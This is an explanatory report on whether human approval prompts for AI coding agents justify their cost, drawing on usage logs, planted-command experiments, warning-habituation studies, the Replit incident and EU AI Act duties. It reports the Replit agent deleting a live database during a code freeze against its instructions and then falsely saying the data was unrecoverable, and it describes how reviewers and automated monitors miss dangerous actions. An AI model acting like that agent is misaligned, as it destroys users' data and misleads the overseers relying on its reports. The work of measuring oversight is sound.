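More pull requests also mean more reviewing. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, two companies that Anthropic presents as examples, still review the finished pull requests. If a team spends 20 hours a week on such reviews, 25% more pull requests would add another five hours. This extra work for colleagues would offset part of the time saved on prompts.

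### When it is rational to ignore a precaution

Computer security researchers had this argument long before coding agents existed. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignored advice about passwords and suspicious websites were behaving rationally, because following it would cost them more than the attacks did. Herley proposed that advice is worth following only if following it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm. This is the same inequality as the one for refund reviews, with Δp in place of p × d.

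If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours sorting it out, the average user loses six minutes a year. Even perfect protection is therefore worthwhile only if it takes no more than about one second a day. Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank's website to steal passwords. With 0.37% of users falling victim each year and losing ten hours each, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would have taken 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the average loss.

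His other main example was the warning browsers show when a site's security certificate is faulty. Herley could find no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm, so practically all were false alarms. But he also observed that criminals avoided faulty certificates because of the warnings. A control can therefore prevent harm without catching anyone. If the shop's reviewers never find a fraudulent refund, the approval step may be pointless, or fraudsters may know about it and go elsewhere.

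A year earlier, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks of complying, both those they had experienced and those they expected. They complied up to a point, then complied less. Beautement and colleagues therefore advised organisations to treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters most. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, identified conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules.

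The same argument applies to permission prompts. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at three seconds each spends five minutes a day on them, or 20 hours over 240 working days. By Herley's rule, the prompts are worth answering only if they prevent more than 20 hours' worth of damage a year. They may not prevent that much for someone working alone on files that version control can restore, but if an agent can reach a company's customer database, preventing one deletion could justify many years of prompts.

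In the second case, though, most of the damage falls on other people, and the developer may not count it. Anderson, who helped found the economics of information security, points out in *The Threat* that things go wrong when one party guards a system and another bears the losses if it fails. Suppose one action in 10,000 by the shop's agent reveals customers' private data, which costs the shop $4,000 and its customers $16,000. A $0.50 review that catches 80% of these cases saves the shop only $0.32 per action, so the shop is better off skipping it. But the review would also save the customers $1.28 per action, so its total savings of $1.60 exceed its cost.

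Herley's phishing example largely holds up against this objection. American banks generally reimbursed their customers, so a careless user did leave someone else to pay, but Herley compared total costs. He estimated all phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, whoever bore them, and the cost of everybody spending a minute a day checking web addresses at $15.9 billion. Anyone who calls a control overkill on Herley's grounds needs a similar comparison that includes the losses of customers and other outsiders.

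The person who demands a control may also ignore the burden it puts on others. Herley compared people who issue security advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because each new rule uses up a little more of a shared supply of attention. A compliance department that requires approval for every $20 refund uses up the support staff's attention in the same way.

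## What usage records show about approval prompts

Coding tools record how users respond to permission requests, and these records can be used to check what developers say about themselves. Just under half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. Logs show how often people approve or refuse requests, interrupt the agent or turn the requests off, but not whether they read them. Most of the published figures come from companies that make the tools.

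### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest account. It draws on records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public interface (API), through which other companies' software calls Claude. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but sees only single tool calls on the API, such as one file edit or one email. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff didn't read the records. Claude classified them, judging for instance how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

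In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

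That may be true of many of them, but the two curves cover all interactive sessions, so they don't show that the people who turned off approval also interrupt more. The extra interruptions could all come from sessions in which users still approve by hand. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The users at the far end of the curve are also unusually active. They all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

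In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. None of these reasons clearly involves stopping a dangerous action. An interruption also works only if it comes in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder can finish before the user can stop it.

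### Tool calls in other companies' software

Among usage records, the API figures come closest to evidence about developers. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Human involvement "in some way" is a broad category. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, which in effect makes the 27% of calls without a human a minimum. The mistake could arise with the farm-supply shop's refund agent. If a customer writes a complaint and the agent pays her, the record contains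 a human's words even though nobody at the shop supervised the refund.

Anthropic may also miss some supervision. If the shop's software held each payment for a manager's approval after Claude requested it, Anthropic would see the request but not the manager's review. Some of the riskiest calls also appear to be security tests rather than real work.

The sample is made up of individual calls, so an agent that edits 500 files counts 125 times as much as a refund agent that makes four calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and customer service for no more than a few per cent. The low share of irreversible actions is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, such as the refund agent, which moves money in one of its four calls.

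Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Either could explain the drop even if nobody thinks complex work is safer.

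### Approvals, rules and sessions without prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second set of figures, to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, though the counts themselves are simple:

| Measure in Claude Code | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
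| Active command-line users who have made a rule allowing certain shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission prompts off | 25% |

Users' rules for skipping approval prompts are often very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both percentages are shares of all active command-line users, almost everyone who has made a rule has made one of these two kinds.

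The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories, which provide an outside check on Anthropic's figures. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any program in Node.js (which runs JavaScript), and 2.6% allowed direct use of a shell, so at most 31.5% allowed one of the three. That is well below Anthropic's 48%, but UpGuard published in January and Anthropic's figures are from June. Anthropic reports that the share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. UpGuard also counted files rather than developers, and one developer can have many files.

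UpGuard found that 22.2% of the settings files it examined let the agent delete files without asking, and only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding any action. It attributes this to convenience, but also notes that Claude Code offers to add a permission rule after repeated similar requests, and that this rule may allow a command with any arguments. Some developers who let the agent run any Python program probably only wanted to stop the prompts for one.

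OpenAI has seen the same thing among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". It also describes frustrated users switching to a mode with no enforced limits.

### Four readings of a 97% approval rate

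Developers could approve nearly everything for several reasons, and each leads to different expectations about the rest of the data.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Users find the prompts needless | They turn prompts off where an action can do little harm and keep them elsewhere |
| Users are worn down | They refuse less as prompts pile up, and refuse more when a request is unusual |
| Most requests are safe | An attentive reviewer would approve nearly as many |
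| Users watch and interrupt instead | People who stop approving stay at the screen and step in more often |

There is good evidence that most requests are safe. In an illustrative snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. An automatic reviewer, instructed to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, allowed 713 of the 720, or 99%. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automatic reviewer at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. These reviewers make mistakes, and their makers want them to interrupt rarely. Still, if only 1% to 4% of requests should be refused, a perfectly attentive developer would also approve 96% to 99%.

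A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a developer is careful or careless. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each refuses 30. One refuses all ten harmful requests and 20 others that she finds clumsy. The other refuses 30 harmless requests, more or less at random, and approves all ten harmful ones. Measuring the catch rate, d, requires an experiment with planted dangerous commands, such as the one Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers.

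The 97% approval rate also leaves out the developers who have the least patience with prompts, because it doesn't count sessions started with prompts off or commands that a rule already allows. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in its earlier article on how it built auto mode, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3% while rules were spreading. If people had silenced only routine requests, refusals should have become more common, because the remaining requests would be more unusual. The fall could be due to worn-down users or better agents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both rates in the same way.

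The rules and the promptless sessions show that many developers find the prompts a nuisance. It is less clear whether they consider them unnecessary, since developers could turn them off out of either fatigue or confidence. Developers who had weighed the need for prompts should at least keep them for riskier commands. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were less willing to approve a request to delete files, yet more than a fifth of UpGuard's files contain rules that approve all such requests in advance. That looks more like getting rid of an annoyance than deciding, command by command, which checks are unnecessary.

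Data from outside Anthropic gives weaker support to the idea that users watch the agent instead of approving each action. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers chose to log their work with coding agents. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. The rate was stable over time, and it stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote none of the final code or nearly all of it. If people compensated for greater autonomy by watching more closely, they would probably interrupt more often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

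Watching agents is also harder when several run at once. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. The heaviest users are therefore the least likely to be following every step.

Anthropic has suggested that agents share the work of oversight by stopping to ask when they are unsure. In its February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers in that study are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes it, so differences between the users may explain the gap.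 Even so, an agent without approval steps may not ask before it does something doubtful.

### Why users reject plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for the user to accept it before changing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, about 13 times the rate for single permission requests. This suggests that developers don't click "yes" to everything or consider being asked a waste of time.

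The data from Baumann and colleagues are consistent with this. The plan hand-over makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it is the last tool call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupt. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of turns as of sessions, about 69%, then users interrupted roughly 7,100 turns, around 1,000 of them at a hand-over. The dataset contains 2,966 hand-overs, so users would have stopped about 35% of plans. The estimate is crude, but it comes from records that Anthropic didn't select, and it is close to 39%.

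Plans differ from permission requests in several ways that could each explain the gap. There is only about one plan for every 670 tool calls, so plans don't wear people out. They describe the goal and the method in ordinary language, while a permission request may show a single line of code whose purpose is unclear. Users can also reject a plan without having to undo any work. And a plan is much more likely to contain something the user wants changed, such as the wrong database library, but rejecting it for that reason doesn't prevent any harm in the sense of the earlier inequality.

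The plan rejections don't settle whether fatigue or safe requests explain the 97%, because an alert developer would also reject many plans and few commands. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to be consulted, whereas in manual mode Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections, according to Anthropic's documentation. The rejections do show that many users of the same tool engage with a decision when it is large enough to be worth their time, so their complaint is better described as too many small questions than as too much oversight.

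Most of the 15 agent systems with approval during a run that Wang and colleagues examined still prompt users to approve single commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, by contrast prompts users to approve the plan and again when the code is ready, and lets them comment on the plan.

The farm-supply shop could do something similar. Suppose a flood destroys a warehouse and 200 orders with it. A manager who receives 200 separate refund requests will probably approve the last hundred without looking. If she receives one plan that lists the orders by value, she may notice that it includes a $20,000 tractor that was never in the warehouse. The shop would then have to ensure that the agent refunds only the orders on the list, because approving a plan does little good if the agent can depart from it.

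### Review after the agent has finished

Prompt logs don't record what people check later. In the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code users objected after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or rejecting its work. A language model identified these objections, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is about ten times the rate of interruptions. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote remained in what users finally saved. These developers clearly check the results, even if they pay little attention to the commands that produce them.

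The final check before code joins a project is less consistent. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* covers 268 agent-written pull requests merged into larger public repositories between 16 July and 14 August 2026. Someone other than the author reviewed 45.5% of them on GitHub, with a margin of error of six points. The share was 44.4% for Claude Code, 32% for Codex and 79.5% for GitHub Copilot, though each figure must be based on few pull requests. These figures don't count developers who read their own agent's code before accepting it, so the true amount of checking is higher.

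Manual checking of AI changes may be falling. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports from Cursor's data that the share of work saved without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% within a month in 2026, as two stronger models came out. His heading describes this as a share of AI changes, but his text describes it as a share of developers, which would be a very different finding. The top tenth of Cursor's users consume nearly two thirds of all the text its models process. If they also produce two thirds of the changes, and half of them stopped checking manually, the share of unchecked changes would rise by up to 33 points while the other 95% of developers carried on as before.

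Late review works for code that a developer can still throw away, but not for payments. The shop can't copy the habits of coding-agent users without adding a delay or a limit on the agent's spending.

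## Experiments on whether human approval catches dangerous actions

A developer who calls approval steps useless is making a claim about the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. An experiment can test that claim by planting dangerous actions and measuring the share that reviewers stop. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't measure this.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

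Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, which automatically checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode stopped 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
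| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the check alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They caught six, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

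Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed the same throughout. Some of this decline may reflect a change in which testers were counted, since a tester who clicks through everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. But even at the start, testers did worse than the most exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, who was still 20% reliable. Fewer prompts would have helped them somewhat, but tiredness during the session can't be the main reason they missed so much.

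### The cost rule with a measured catch rate

In the farm-supply shop's first example, an assumed catch rate of 80% made a $0.50 review worthwhile, because it prevented $1.60 of expected loss. With the testers' catch rate, it prevents

0.0001 × 0.136 × $20,000 = $0.27,

and the check no longer pays. It doesn't pay at the early-session rate of 17% either ($0.34), and after 50 prompts each review prevents only $0.10. A developer who called this approval step overkill because "staff approve everything anyway" would be right.

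However, the $0.50 pays for a full minute of review, and a reviewer who misses most dangerous requests probably spends less time than that on each. Three seconds at $30 an hour costs 2.5 cents, much less than the 27 cents of loss it prevents. Even a careless review can therefore be worthwhile when the possible loss is large and nothing better is available.

An automated check that matched the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's would be much better, preventing $1.78 of loss per refund for perhaps a cent. The remaining 11% of the harm would come to $0.22 per refund. A person who caught 5% of it, the same rate as the testers, would prevent about a cent of loss, and even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $0.22, less than half the cost of a one-minute review. With these figures, having a person review every refund after the automated check would cost more than it saved, however good the reviewer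 was.

### Paid testers and real sessions

Anthropic sells Claude Code, chose what to test, and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing they approved there could do any harm. A developer working on her own project might recognise that a command would delete the only copy of a customer list. But people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual. Developers may well do better in their own projects, but they would have to do nearly twice as well to reach the 25% at which the first example breaks even.

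Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this experiment, and a check that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. Auto mode is unlikely to have scored well simply by refusing a lot, because its false-block rate was 0.4% in the earlier test on employees' sessions. However, it also missed more in that test (17%, compared with 11% here).

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them for review. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

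This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the harm rate in manual sessions even if approval helped. Counting only flagged sessions can also make the harm rates differ between modes. Suppose developers run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

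On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic, acting here as an application developer, decided that users didn't need to approve every action. But it replaced the approval step with another control, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

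The cost rule supports this exception. If a harmful action would lose $1 million instead of $20,000, a reviewer who caught 80% of what the automated check missed would prevent $8.80 of loss per action, well above the $0.50 cost. A reviewer who caught only 5% would prevent $0.55, barely covering the cost. The advice therefore depends on how closely people review these actions, and people who are careful with other reviews may not be careful with these. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

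### Why people stop noticing warnings

Security researchers found similar behaviour long before coding agents existed. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, almost the same share as in Anthropic's experiment. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the same group found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly.

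Those studies showed people many warnings in one sitting. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested habituation at a more natural pace. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students had to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data, and they passed a quiz on these rules before starting.

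The students refused 87% of the forbidden apps at first but only 64% by the end, although they saw fewer than five warnings a day. The rate fell to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing colour, symbol or animation. Students did somewhat better after a day or more without warnings, but not enough to make up for the overall decline.

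Habits from other software may explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. People may therefore ignore a new warning because it resembles hundreds of harmless notifications. The effect was smaller when security warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. A shop whose refund approval requests look like its "new message" pop-ups could cheaply redesign the requests.

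Some approval prompts give too little information for even an attentive user to catch a dangerous action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had lacked necessary information, for example by showing a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in production systems have this weakness because they show a raw command on a single line. More informative previews exist, but they mostly accompany file edits and plans.

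### Rules made in advance

A team could ask people for general rules instead of hundreds of separate decisions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They probably resemble the shop's support staff more than Anthropic's testers do. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

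One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The model couldn't block anything itself. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

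| | Approved each action | Model passed on doubtful actions | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, plus or minus 12. The difference from the second group was less certain. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

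For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering with the tasks, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and "ask" must have seemed the careful choice. All three groups felt about equally in control. If the shop's manager writes "ask me about refunds over $100", she chooses which refunds to review, but the rule protects the shop only if she refuses the bad ones.

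Some of the approvals in this study were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't called for but most travellers would be happy with. Participants also had no real money at stake. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people keep an agent to its instructions, which isn't quite the same as how often they catch harm.

Still, the first group stopped 60% of unrequested actions, compared with 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Yan described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 requests deserved questioning. In the study by Vance and colleagues, 37% of the warnings concerned forbidden apps, and students also refused more than half of those apps. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what happens in a working product. People may be better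 at finding problems when problems are common.

If so, showing reviewers only suspicious requests should raise their catch rate. Yan's second group is a small test of this, since seven of its ten prompts concerned unrequested actions. Filtering saved time, but this group blocked no more of the unrequested actions than the group that saw everything. The six-point difference could be chance, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so filtering could still help over a full working day.

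### Checks at the right moment

Timing can also make a check worthwhile. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at chosen points along the way. The method picks the points that minimise expected total time, given how reliable each step is and how long it takes to check, find a mistake and redo the work.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps of ten seconds each and makes a mistake at step two. If the user discovers this at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the user checks after step five, the agent redoes only four steps, which saves 50 seconds minus the time for the check. But if the mistake comes at step nine, the user finds nothing at the check after step five, and the check only adds time.

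The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks along the way, they finished 13.5% sooner on average, in 229 seconds instead of 265. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. This is good evidence that people don't find every interruption excessive.

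Participants were less good at judging where they needed checks. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected to check it less, but checks saved the most time on that task (17%). A developer who leaves out a check because the task seems easy could make the same mistake.

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step, so only about a third of tasks would finish without an error. At 99% per step, an agent would complete a 12-step task correctly 89% of the time, and most checks along the way would only confirm good work. The researchers also treated every mistake as something the agent can redo, but a refund sent to the wrong customer does much more harm than another ten seconds of the agent's work. They measured time and preference, not how often people stop a dangerous action. They suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate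 the agent is.

### Repairing approval or replacing it

If people are bad at approving actions, a team can either help them improve or give them something else to do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for helping them improve. They say companies build agents that produce more material than anyone can follow and interrupt users with requests that are hard to judge, then hold those users responsible for catching mistakes. They also say users do less of the work themselves and lose the skill to recognise when it has gone wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency.

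They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success when it trains its next model, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than easy to check. They don't document a case of this.

The experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. Attention clearly declines as requests accumulate, and even modest changes to a warning's appearance helped Vance's students. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of work, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, so it is weak evidence about a support worker who approves refunds.

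Mitchell and colleagues recommend many fixes, such as having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, or regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could also make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it. A programmer approving her own agent's actions doesn't meet that last condition, because she wants the agent to finish. The shop could meet it by not paying its reviewers per refund cleared.

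The argument for replacing human approval with automated checks is that these repairs take time and reviewers, unlike software, would still get tired. Anthropic argues that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It would rather have software decide routine cases and leave people to review the finished code and the few high-stakes changes. Many developers seem to want something similar. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

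The two sides agree more than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues don't defend a prompt for every command; they also favour limits on what agents may do alone, automatic checks before human review, and approval of related actions in one batch. They disagree more with people who expect better explanations and logs to be enough, since a tired reviewer may not read those either. For routine actions, the case for replacing human approval is stronger, if the automated check works as well in the team's own product as it did in Anthropic's test. For rare actions that could be extremely costly, the quality of the reviewer still matters a great deal, and the proposed improvements to human review are worth trying.

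Nobody has yet shown how well most of these repairs work for agents, and research on AI-written code has a similar gap. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 sources, mainly about programming by telling a model what the software should do. Of the 146 directly about this practice, only 58 were empirical studies or tool evaluations, and most of the rest were experience reports and opinion pieces. The reviewers list evaluating safeguards as a task for future research.

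A team can measure its own reviewers without waiting for that research. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests. Suppose the shop adds 20 fake harmful refunds to a month of reviews, set up so that no money moves if someone approves them. If staff catch 16, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%, clearly above the 25% that the first example requires. If they catch three, as Anthropic's testers would have on average, the shop has good reason to change or drop the approval step. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff who know about the test may learn to spot the fakes instead of real fraud.

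## Incidents and legal duties that lead teams to add oversight

A shop can plant fake refunds to test, with little risk, whether its reviewers are paying attention. Replit, whose platform lets people build and run software with an AI agent, learned about its controls from a real failure.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Its instructions also required it to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports.

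Lemkin wanted an approval step and apparently thought he had one. But an LLM may fail to follow an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data without anyone's permission. With a real approval step, software between the agent and the database would have blocked the command until Lemkin allowed it. Giving the agent access only to a test copy would have prevented the deletion without anyone supervising it.

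In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would limit access by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which he expected to prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its system for restoring earlier data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. That mode would let users consider a plan before the agent acts, but none of the changes Fortune describes requires a person to approve each command.

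Nobody in this incident is known to have dismissed oversight as overkill. The user asked for more of it than the product enforced, and Fortune doesn't report whether Replit had considered separating the databases and decided against it.

Asking permission for every command is much harder to justify once the agent works only on a test copy. The farm-supply shop can't use that fix, because its refund agent has to move real money. But it can set the payment system to reject refunds over $500 until a manager approves them. This is more reliable than a prompt telling the model to ask a manager, because the model may fail to do so.

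When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced messages saying that it had "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did, so the agent's account of its own behaviour deserves little weight. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, nevertheless lists permanent data loss. Anyone who used this entry to estimate L, the loss from a harmful action, would set it too high.

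### Why incidents give no failure rate

Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the Replit deletion alongside smaller cases in which agents deleted files. People hear about such cases because someone reported the failure, and few people write about sessions in which an agent with the same access followed instructions.

Suppose reporters find 100 serious deletions in a year, each costing $20,000. The news coverage would look the same whether agents took a million comparable actions that year or 100 million, but the value of reviewing each action would differ. With a million actions, one in 10,000 was harmful, and a $0.50 review that catches 80% of harmful actions would have prevented an average loss of $1.60 per action. With 100 million, the same review would have prevented less than two cents per action.

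A larger collection of failures has the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and in 80 of them (28%) the user had let the agent act without asking. That share means little without knowing how often users do this overall. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start that way. If the agents in the 290 reports were generally run without prompts equally often, such sessions were only slightly over-represented among the failures. The two figures come from different tools and periods, so comparing them can't show whether prompts help.

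Incidents are useful mainly for showing that a failure is possible and which control was missing. The Replit deletion should persuade developers that an instruction in the prompt is not an approval step, even if such deletions are rare.

### What EU law requires

For some applications, a team will soon have to provide human oversight even if it thinks the oversight isn't worthwhile. The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for systems it classes as high-risk between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses the system, so a company that builds a hiring tool for itself is both a provider and a deployer.

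Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output automatically;
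- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

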